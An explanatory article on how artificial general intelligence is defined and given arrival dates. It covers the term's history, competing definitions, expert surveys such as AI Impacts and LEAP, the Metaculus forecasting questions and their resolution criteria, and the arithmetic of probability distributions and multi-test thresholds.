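# AGI as a single dated threshold in forecasts and contracts

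## What it takes to give AGI an arrival date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People have been putting dates on it for decades without agreeing on what it is. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that it was already here, in the large language models then behind chatbots, as Musser (2026) recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects people to later date it to around September 2026, when his company released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The expert surveys that Aguilera Briones (2026) cites in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* give even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047.

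Some of this disagreement is about how fast AI is moving, but a good deal of it is about what "AGI" means. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said after Brockman that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

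### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it for a system that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is “usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations” that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The system did not have to be conscious. He thought such systems might come within the first few decades of the 21st century. He expected them to develop through odd and varied forms, “bypassing human equivalence”, which makes it unlikely that machines would match people on any particular day.

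Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who made the term popular, had not seen Gubrud's paper. According to his *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was “Real AI”, which he considered too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested “artificial general intelligence”. Goertzel was lukewarm about the term but adopted it. He and Pennachin did not use “strong AI”, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because philosophers already used it for the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

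The term entered company strategy in April 2018, when OpenAI published a charter pledging to make AGI benefit all of humanity. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft later drew on that wording. OpenAI has not kept strictly to this definition. When it announced a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in July 2019, it set a higher standard than most paid work requires, describing AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human (OpenAI, 2019). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of purpose, keeps AGI in the mission but does not define it.

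### Definitions that pick out different things

Not all definitions of AGI are based on economic work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on ability. A system counts as AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in “cognitive versatility and proficiency”, meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The paper assesses both with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. It explicitly defines human-level AI, not “economy-level” AI, since it leaves out specialised job knowledge. Goertzel emphasised autonomy. Under his definition, quoted in the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, an AGI has “a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control” and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

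A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that did most office work better than people but kept no lasting memory of what it learned on the job might well satisfy OpenAI's charter. It would fall short of the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues, who give long-term memory storage a tenth of their total score. (OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero on that tenth in 2025, and 57% overall.) A model that only ever acted on instructions could in principle score full marks on their tests and still lack self-control in Goertzel's sense.

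Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test used five families of definition, along with the sceptical position that nobody can settle the matter with a yes or a no. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under the families based on levels of capability, on psychological testing and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic family gave no verdict for lack of evidence about AI replacing labour, and the sceptical position rules out a verdict. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may well have changed with newer models. The verdicts differed because the families measure different things, which remains true however much models improve.

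### The five parts of a dated threshold

A threshold is a point on a scale of capability that a system either has or has not reached. Its arrival date is the date when a system first reaches that point, or when somebody judges that one has. Fixing this date takes more than a definition, as an insurance example can show. Suppose a householder beside a river buys a policy that pays a flat 20,000 euros if there is a flood.

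| Part | What it settles | In the flood policy |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as crossing the line | The river stands at least 4 metres above its normal level at the town bridge |
| Test | How anyone finds out | An hourly reading from the gauge on the bridge |
| Judge | Whose word is final | The national water agency |
| Date rule | Which moment counts | The hour of the first reading at 4 metres, however late the agency publishes it |
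| Consequence | What changes | The insurer owes the householder 20,000 euros |

Flood damage has no such threshold. A policyholder may have a flooded cellar at 3.9 metres and receive nothing, while another on higher ground may be paid at 4 metres with dry floors. A legal age works similarly. People mature gradually, but a shopkeeper can check a date of birth and can't check maturity. People accept these somewhat arbitrary lines because the gauge works, the agency has no stake in the payout, and the birth certificate has a date on it.

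AGI has no gauge. The AGI Society found no generally accepted empirical test for it, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the “general” in the name probably means there never will be a single one. Even a good test needs rules about how to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, in which a model has to work out the goals without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Had somebody set the threshold for AGI at 90%, the choice of adapter would have decided whether it had arrived. (ARC Prize itself cautions that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.)

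Choosing who judges is a harder problem. Aguilera Briones gives it more attention than most writers on definitions do, asking of any proposed threshold who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it later. Aguilera Briones draws a comparison with a safety standard that a company writes for itself. The public has reason to distrust such a standard even if its technical content is sound. The insurer in the flood policy does not read the gauge, but the company that knows an AI model best usually has a financial stake in whether it counts as AGI.

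Giving AGI an arrival date also requires a rule for choosing the date. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. If an unreleased model of that kind crosses some threshold, the arrival date could be the day training ended, the day of release or the day an outside examiner confirmed the result, and these may be months apart. Economic definitions raise a similar problem. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes world economic growth of 10% a year among the definitions in *AGI*, and statisticians could confirm that growth only after the year was over.

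Many dated thresholds have no consequences, and a forecaster who answers a survey takes on no obligation. In its charter, however, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but the typical trigger it gives is a forecast made before AGI is built, “a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.”

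### How a forecast of a date works

A better-than-even chance of AGI within two years is one point on a probability curve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says forecasters commonly guess which developments matter most and use that guess to produce a probability distribution over when AGI will be developed.

The forecaster first settles on a threshold, then divides 100% among the coming years, keeping some back for “later or never”. Write p(s) for the probability that AGI arrives in year s. The cumulative probability, the chance that it has arrived by the end of year t, is then the running total

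F(t) = p(2027) + p(2028) + … + p(t).

This total can never fall. The median date is the first year in which it reaches 50%. Here are invented numbers for two forecasters, Anna and Ben, who have agreed on the same threshold.

| Period | Anna: chance of arrival in the period | Anna: cumulative | Ben: chance of arrival in the period | Ben: cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
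| 2031–2035 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2036–2040 | 35% | 85% | 5% | 55% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 95% | 10% | 65% |
| 2051–2070 | 3% | 98% | 15% | 80% |

Anna assigns a 2% chance to AGI arriving later or never, and Ben assigns 20%. Both have a median date of 2035, so reporting only the median would hide how much their forecasts differ. Ben thinks arrival by 2030 is three times as likely as Anna does, which matters a great deal to a government deciding what to prepare for this decade. He also gives a 35% chance that AGI will not arrive until after 2050, if at all, compared with her 5%.

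The median year is also not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. If Anna spreads her 40% evenly over 2031 to 2035, she gives 2035 itself an 8% probability. Ben gives it 4%.

The spread also determines how a forecast should change as time passes. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and neither forecaster has learned anything else. Each must then remove the first row and rescale the rest. Of Anna's remaining 90 points, half fall before about the end of 2036, so her median slips by about a year. Ben has 70 points left and needs 35 to reach his new median. He reaches 20 by 2035, 25 by 2040 and 35 by 2050, so his median slips by fifteen years. Someone who saw only the two medians might conclude that Ben had lost confidence in his forecast, but the whole shift follows from the probabilities he started with.

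In 2011 Shane Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe intervened. People usually quote the 2028 date without the 32-year spread around it. He still says 2028, but The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI” by 2028* that the date now applies to “minimal AGI”, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, with “full AGI” following three to six years later. His forecast is unchanged only if minimal AGI is what he meant by “human level” in 2011, and he admitted at the time that the term was vague.

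Legg's two stages suggest a different way of forecasting. *agi (disambiguation)* argues that AGI is already arriving in fits and starts, unlike a nuclear weapon, which a country either has or does not have. If that is right, a forecaster could instead predict a graded measure for any given year, such as a test score or the length of task a system can finish. This raises the question of what surveys, forecasting platforms, contracts and company targets gain and lose by using a single date. One real gain may be a definite condition to act on, just as a flood insurer needs a specified river level to decide when to pay out.

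A single arrival date may also repeat an old story in which one machine becomes a mind at one moment and everything changes. Musser compares the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with two dates from fiction: January 12, 1992, when HAL 9000 went into operation in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and August 29, 1997, when Skynet became "a new order of intelligence" in the *Terminator* films. Gubrud left consciousness out of the definition of AGI in 1997, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI nowadays mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

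## Expert surveys: two wordings of full automation, decades apart

The even odds by 2047 that Aguilera Briones cites come from a survey of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. They published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. They asked about full automation in two wordings that mean nearly the same thing. The median date was 2047 for one wording and 2116 for the other.

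AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, had run earlier versions of the survey in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 the team emailed everyone it could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading venues for AI research. More than 18,000 emails arrived and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. (The 2022 survey drew 738 responses from authors at two conferences, a rate of 17%.) The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought “a great deal” about when machines would reach human level. This is reassuring about bias, but it also means that most of the dates came from AI researchers who had not made a special study of the question.

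### The two questions

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when machines can, without help, do “every task better and more cheaply than human workers”. They defined full automation of labour (FAOL) as achieved when “all occupations are fully automatable”, meaning that for any occupation, “unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers”. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also told respondents to “Think feasibility, not adoption”, so a machine that could do a job counts even if nobody uses it.

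| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the one for FAOL moved 48 years closer. That still left 69 years between them. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. (Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2138 in one place and 2136 in another.)

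### Why the gap is a puzzle

Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines can then do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and for any year t it should be at least as likely:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The researchers expect FAOL later than HLMI, though it might come sooner, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that, under the original method, FAOL does not reach a 20% chance until 2051, four years after HLMI reaches 50%.

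The HLMI forecast also conflicts with the answers to a much narrower question. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That means about 2050, three years after the date they gave for AI doing every task, which would include solving such a problem.

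Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL. People may think of an occupation as more than its tasks. Other answers in the survey give this some support. Respondents expected AI to be able to run a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper about it before HLMI, but they expected the full automation of “AI researcher” as an occupation after HLMI. Researchers also choose which questions to study and supervise students, but those are tasks too, and the HLMI question covers every task.

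Another possibility is that respondents confused feasibility with adoption. “Full automation of labour” sounds like a change in the economy, which employers, regulators and unions could hold up for decades. The question is not about adoption, and the instruction rules it out. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring “not just capability but also economic deployment”. If specialists writing a review can read the question that way, researchers completing a survey in about 15 minutes may well have done so too.

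The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name and date an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Many named jobs in computing and mathematics, the sciences or medicine. Anyone who has just dated such an occupation will find it difficult to give an earlier date for all occupations. Respondents did not have to identify the hardest task before answering about HLMI.

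The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue “without major negative disruption”, and the FAOL question did not. A respondent who feared a war or a long halt to research could reasonably give FAOL a later date. But the chance of disruption would have to be very large to move a median by seven decades, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Grace and colleagues did not test any of these explanations separately. An obvious first test would be to ask some respondents about FAOL without the list of occupations.

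The researchers also asked respondents how far AI in their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This somewhat favours the earlier date, but the projection is for an easier milestone, since a single area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

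### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The forecast dates also depended on whether respondents had to supply years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents into two groups. The “fixed-probabilities” group received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each was reached. The “fixed-years” group received three periods and estimated the chance of arrival within each.

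These are the median answers about HLMI, before any processing, as Adamczewski reports them.

| Fixed probabilities: “how many years until the chance is…” | Median answer | Fixed years: “how likely is it within…” | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The typical respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put even odds at 20 years, or 2043. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, so the fixed-years group should have answered about 50% when asked about 20 years. Its median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. Asking for a probability instead of a year therefore doubled the time to even odds. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 for the fixed-years group.

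The effect also appears for nearer, more familiar milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for the same 50% chance.

The reason for this is less clear. Asking for the year at which the chance reaches 90% may suggest that the event is almost certain to happen, while a list of periods may suggest a normal waiting time. The difference in question format does not explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the gap appears within each group. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median estimate for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

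### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gave three points, and the published dates come from a curve. Grace and colleagues produced it in four steps.

1. They took a respondent's three pairs of a time t and a probability p.
2. They fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the shape of each curve F. The team chose the numbers that made the squared errors, (p − F(t))², add up to as little as possible over the three points.
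3. For each future year they averaged the heights of all the respondents' curves: F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
4. They read off the year in which this average reached 50%.

The second step fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, which generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When he tried other curves that pass through all three points exactly, the pooled result hardly changed, so this fault matters more for individual respondents than for the headline date.

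Averaging matters much more. Imagine five researchers who put the chance of FAOL by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 97% and 99%. The mean is about 41% and the median is 5%, but none of the five believes anything close to 41%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. A pooled chance of about 50% in the early 22nd century therefore mostly reflects disagreement among researchers, few of whom think the odds are even. The averaged curve for FAOL also doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents think full automation will take many centuries or never happen.

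Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, give them equal weight and take medians instead of means. This produces a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is quite unsure that medians are the better choice, but more confident that any summary should show how far apart the respondents are. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%. Pooling the two questions stops people from quoting whichever date they like, but the 2073 date isn't an answer to either question, and pooling can't show which wording came closer to what the researchers believed.

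His case for pooling rests on how other writers use the survey. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had done something similar in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which gave 37 years until HLMI as its headline figure and acknowledged “biasedly” leaving out the answers about FAOL. Readers who have seen only one date from these surveys have probably seen the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

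### Forecasts for separate tasks, and what happened next

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 separate tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. Each respondent saw four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

The pooled forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. The six tasks expected to take longer were working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, running a machine-learning study and writing it up, wiring a new house, proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem.

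These forecasts were much steadier than the dates for full automation. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the date of even odds moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Over the same period, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a task that people expect in five years cannot move 13 years closer.

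Some of the task forecasts can already be checked. Respondents gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same odds that it could fine-tune an open language model (train it further to do better on a chosen test) by then. AI agents can do both in 2026, so those forecasts were about right or slightly too cautious.

The survey's pooled forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematics problem was about 2050, which was far too late. OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, around September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The survey's wording allows no further human input once the AI has its list of problems, so a strict judge would want to know how much help each system had. Even if a strict reading delayed the date by a few years,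 the forecast would still be about two decades too late.

The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to score. VentureBeat reports it as 22 years, or about 2045. To meet the full description, AI must routinely both come up with such theorems and prove them, so solving a famous problem that people posed long ago meets only part of it.

This suggests that recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, though it doesn't show that HLMI is close, since HLMI also requires machines to do physical work such as wiring a house. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower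 than it was. Later researchers seem to have thought that earlier forecasts erred in the other direction, since 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey had later forecast dates by 2022 and 2023.

People can agree fairly well about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about full automation. So far, near-term accuracy does not show whose long-term dates to trust. Epoch AI compared the accuracy of 2025 forecasts made by people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

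### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results and describes advanced AI as “sooner than we thought”. The questions are nearly the same every year, so researchers still give separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. Most of the questions are not about AGI. For example, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI's role in research and the hiring and value of technology companies, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime.

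But LEAP has also asked for an AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of the human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year that would happen if it did.

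The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it came, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. It would be wrong to report 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. That date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To reach 50% overall, the forecast has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5% of the cases in which agreement does come. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, or about 2057 if the chance rises evenly between them. (This is only a rough conversion, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

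LEAP's definition is much less demanding than HLMI's. It excludes physical work, and a system can meet it while failing at a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. Yet the experts' date is later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though AI had meanwhile advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of people. The experts were also forecasting when a majority of the panel will agree that the definition has been met, which could be years after the first system qualifies. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, this specifies who decides whether the threshold has been reached, but it also mixes a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel's opinions. A footnote on the same page defines AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter than beating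 the 90th percentile.

The same round included questions about a graded measure, the time horizon. METR estimates it by finding how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below a set level. The median expert gave even odds that a system would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The median forecasts for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. There was good evidence that the forecasts were too low within three weeks of the survey opening, while the AGI question may not produce evidence that clear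 for decades.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) also asked about particular abilities by 2030 instead of AGI. They surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the research took place. Among the public, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 91% of staff. Just 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, while more than half of Anthropic's staff thought so. Asking people about their own jobs avoids some of the trouble with FAOL, since they know what the occupation involves.

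### The case for asking the same question again

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace calls the survey's dates rough estimates and says that they are often a better reason to study the question further than to act on the exact numbers. She also argues that policymakers have to guess about the future of AI, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to advise them. Her team deliberately keeps the conflicting wordings to show how much the answers depend on them, and repeats the questions almost word for word to measure change. To keep the results comparable with earlier surveys, it even left a mistake in the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, where the last period is 40 years but should have been 50.

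The logic is that of a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy. It gives the wrong weight but the right change in weight, as long as the error stays the same. If a wording adds a bias b to researchers' real opinion, then

(opinion in 2023 + b) − (opinion in 2022 + b) = opinion in 2023 − opinion in 2022.

The change between 2022 and 2023 holds up well by this standard. The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier, and both shifts were statistically significant in the fixed-probabilities group. The larger sample does not seem to have caused them. Respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave nearly the same date for HLMI as other respondents, and the two groups' dates for FAOL differed by about six years, compared with a shift of 48 years. Even the framing that produced the later HLMI date, at 34 years, was below the previous year's combined figure of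 37.

The change was 13 years on one question and 48 on the other, and these cannot both be the amount by which opinion moved if the questions measure the same opinion. Between 2016 and 2022 the two forecasts moved in opposite directions, with HLMI one year earlier and FAOL about a quarter of a century later. Some of that may be noise, because the FAOL samples in those years were small, at 97 and 202 answers. LEAP is better placed to measure changes in opinion because it can go back to the same people. When 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time, nine months after the first, both groups' average ratings had risen.

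Repeated questions can also show where opinion has stayed the same. AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that AI vastly better than humans at every profession will exist within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 10% in both 2016 and 2023, even though the date researchers forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between those surveys.

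## The Metaculus questions on weakly general and general AI

Forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform that anyone can join, can revise their forecasts whenever they like, whereas AI Impacts finds out whether researchers have changed their minds only when it runs another survey. About 1,800 of them have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and about 1,900 have forecast when the first "general" one will. Both questions have resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question closes and which date counts.

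In a listing from the second half of 2026, the median date was September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. Neither question had resolved. Each date is a forecast of when a system that can pass four particular tests will be announced, and the four tests are different for each question. People often quote these simply as dates for AGI.

### From a forecast to a verdict

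A forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability distribution over dates, like Anna's and Ben's, and the site combines everyone's distributions into one. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed the combined forecast of 1,554 people. It gave a 25% chance of arrival by September 10, 2025, 50% by December 11, 2026 and 75% by October 5, 2029. One per cent lay beyond January 2200, where the question's scale ends. (Another 0.4% lay before the end of March 2020, which had passed long ago without any such system.)

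Metaculus scores its forecasters, which, as The Decoder explains, gives them a reason to be accurate and to keep their forecasts up to date. The scoring rule is logarithmic, so a forecaster's score is roughly the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct date. Anna and Ben both had a median of 2035, but this rule would give them different scores. If AGI arrived in 2028, to which Ben gave 7.5% and Anna 2.5%, he would beat her by ln(7.5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.1. If it arrived in 2035, she would beat him by ln(8 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.7. Nobody can calculate these scores until the question resolves, and the scheduled resolution date for weakly general AI is January 1, 2200.

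Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general question on a site where people bet play money, sets out how that question can resolve. Any of three events is enough, whichever comes first:

1. Somebody directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
2. The developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them.
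3. A committee votes by majority that a system qualifies. Its members are the author of the question and two AI experts whom he chooses.

Metaculus's administrators also decide whether a Turing test was designed well enough to count. The resolution date is the day the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, even if the decision that it qualifies comes later. The date for an unreleased model therefore doesn't depend on when its training ended or when an outside examiner confirmed its capabilities.

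A developer's statement can resolve the question without a demonstration, although the developer has an obvious stake in whether its model counts as general AI and the forecasting site's administrators do not. The statement must be "credible", so somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

Resolving one of these questions directly affects little besides forecasters' scores. But Metaculus also has questions that begin "Five years after AGI", on topics including employment, economic growth and human extinction, and nobody can resolve those without first settling a date for AGI.

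### The two sets of tests

An author listed as Anthony opened the weakly general question on January 18, 2020. The general question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed on August 23. The table shows the weakly general criteria as of March 2023 and the general criteria as of March 2026.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio files |
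| Reasoning and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande | Average at least 90% across all subjects in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and others |
| Exam or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of human students on a full SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, counting only one answer per problem |
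| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judge asks difficult questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common sense. In "the piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes "it" mean the door. The SAT is an American university admissions exam.

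Both questions also require "a single unified software system" that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing the game. This requirement rules out a chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program.

A typical college-educated person should find the tests in the weakly general bundle easy, while each test in the general bundle only has to be one that at least some people can complete.

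Metaculus has changed the wording of the general question. Manifold's copy, which has the older wording, requires at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks question set as well as a 90% average. Under that wording, a system could average 96% and still fail because it scored 74% in one subject. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored the page, only the average requirement remained. The term defined in the weakly general question also changed, from "an artificial general intelligence" in an early version to "an AI system" in the later text.

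All eight tests are fairly short. A system could pass every one and still be unable to complete a project that takes several weeks, which most jobs require. Such a system would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Conversely, a system that outperformed people at nearly all office work could fail to build the model Ferrari.

### A bundle arrives with its slowest part

If a system has to pass four tests, the date on which it qualifies is the date on which it can pass the last of them. Write T₁ to T₄ for the arrival dates of the four parts. The arrival date of the bundle is

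T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

The chance that the bundle has arrived by year t is the chance that all four parts have. Suppose each part is 80% likely by then and the parts are independent of each other. The chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Each part is very likely, but the bundle is less likely than not. Each part would need a probability of about 84% for the bundle to have even odds. If each part had even odds, the bundle would have a chance of about 6%.

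Independence is a simplification, because the same advances in AI tend to help with several tests at once. If all four parts always succeeded or failed together, the bundle would be 80% likely. If no two parts ever failed together, their 20% chances of failure would add up, and the bundle would be 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 20% likely. The real figure for parts like these probably lies between 41%, the figure under independence, and 80%. The bundle can't be more likely than its least likely part, so if three parts are certain and the fourth is 30% likely, the bundle is 30% likely.

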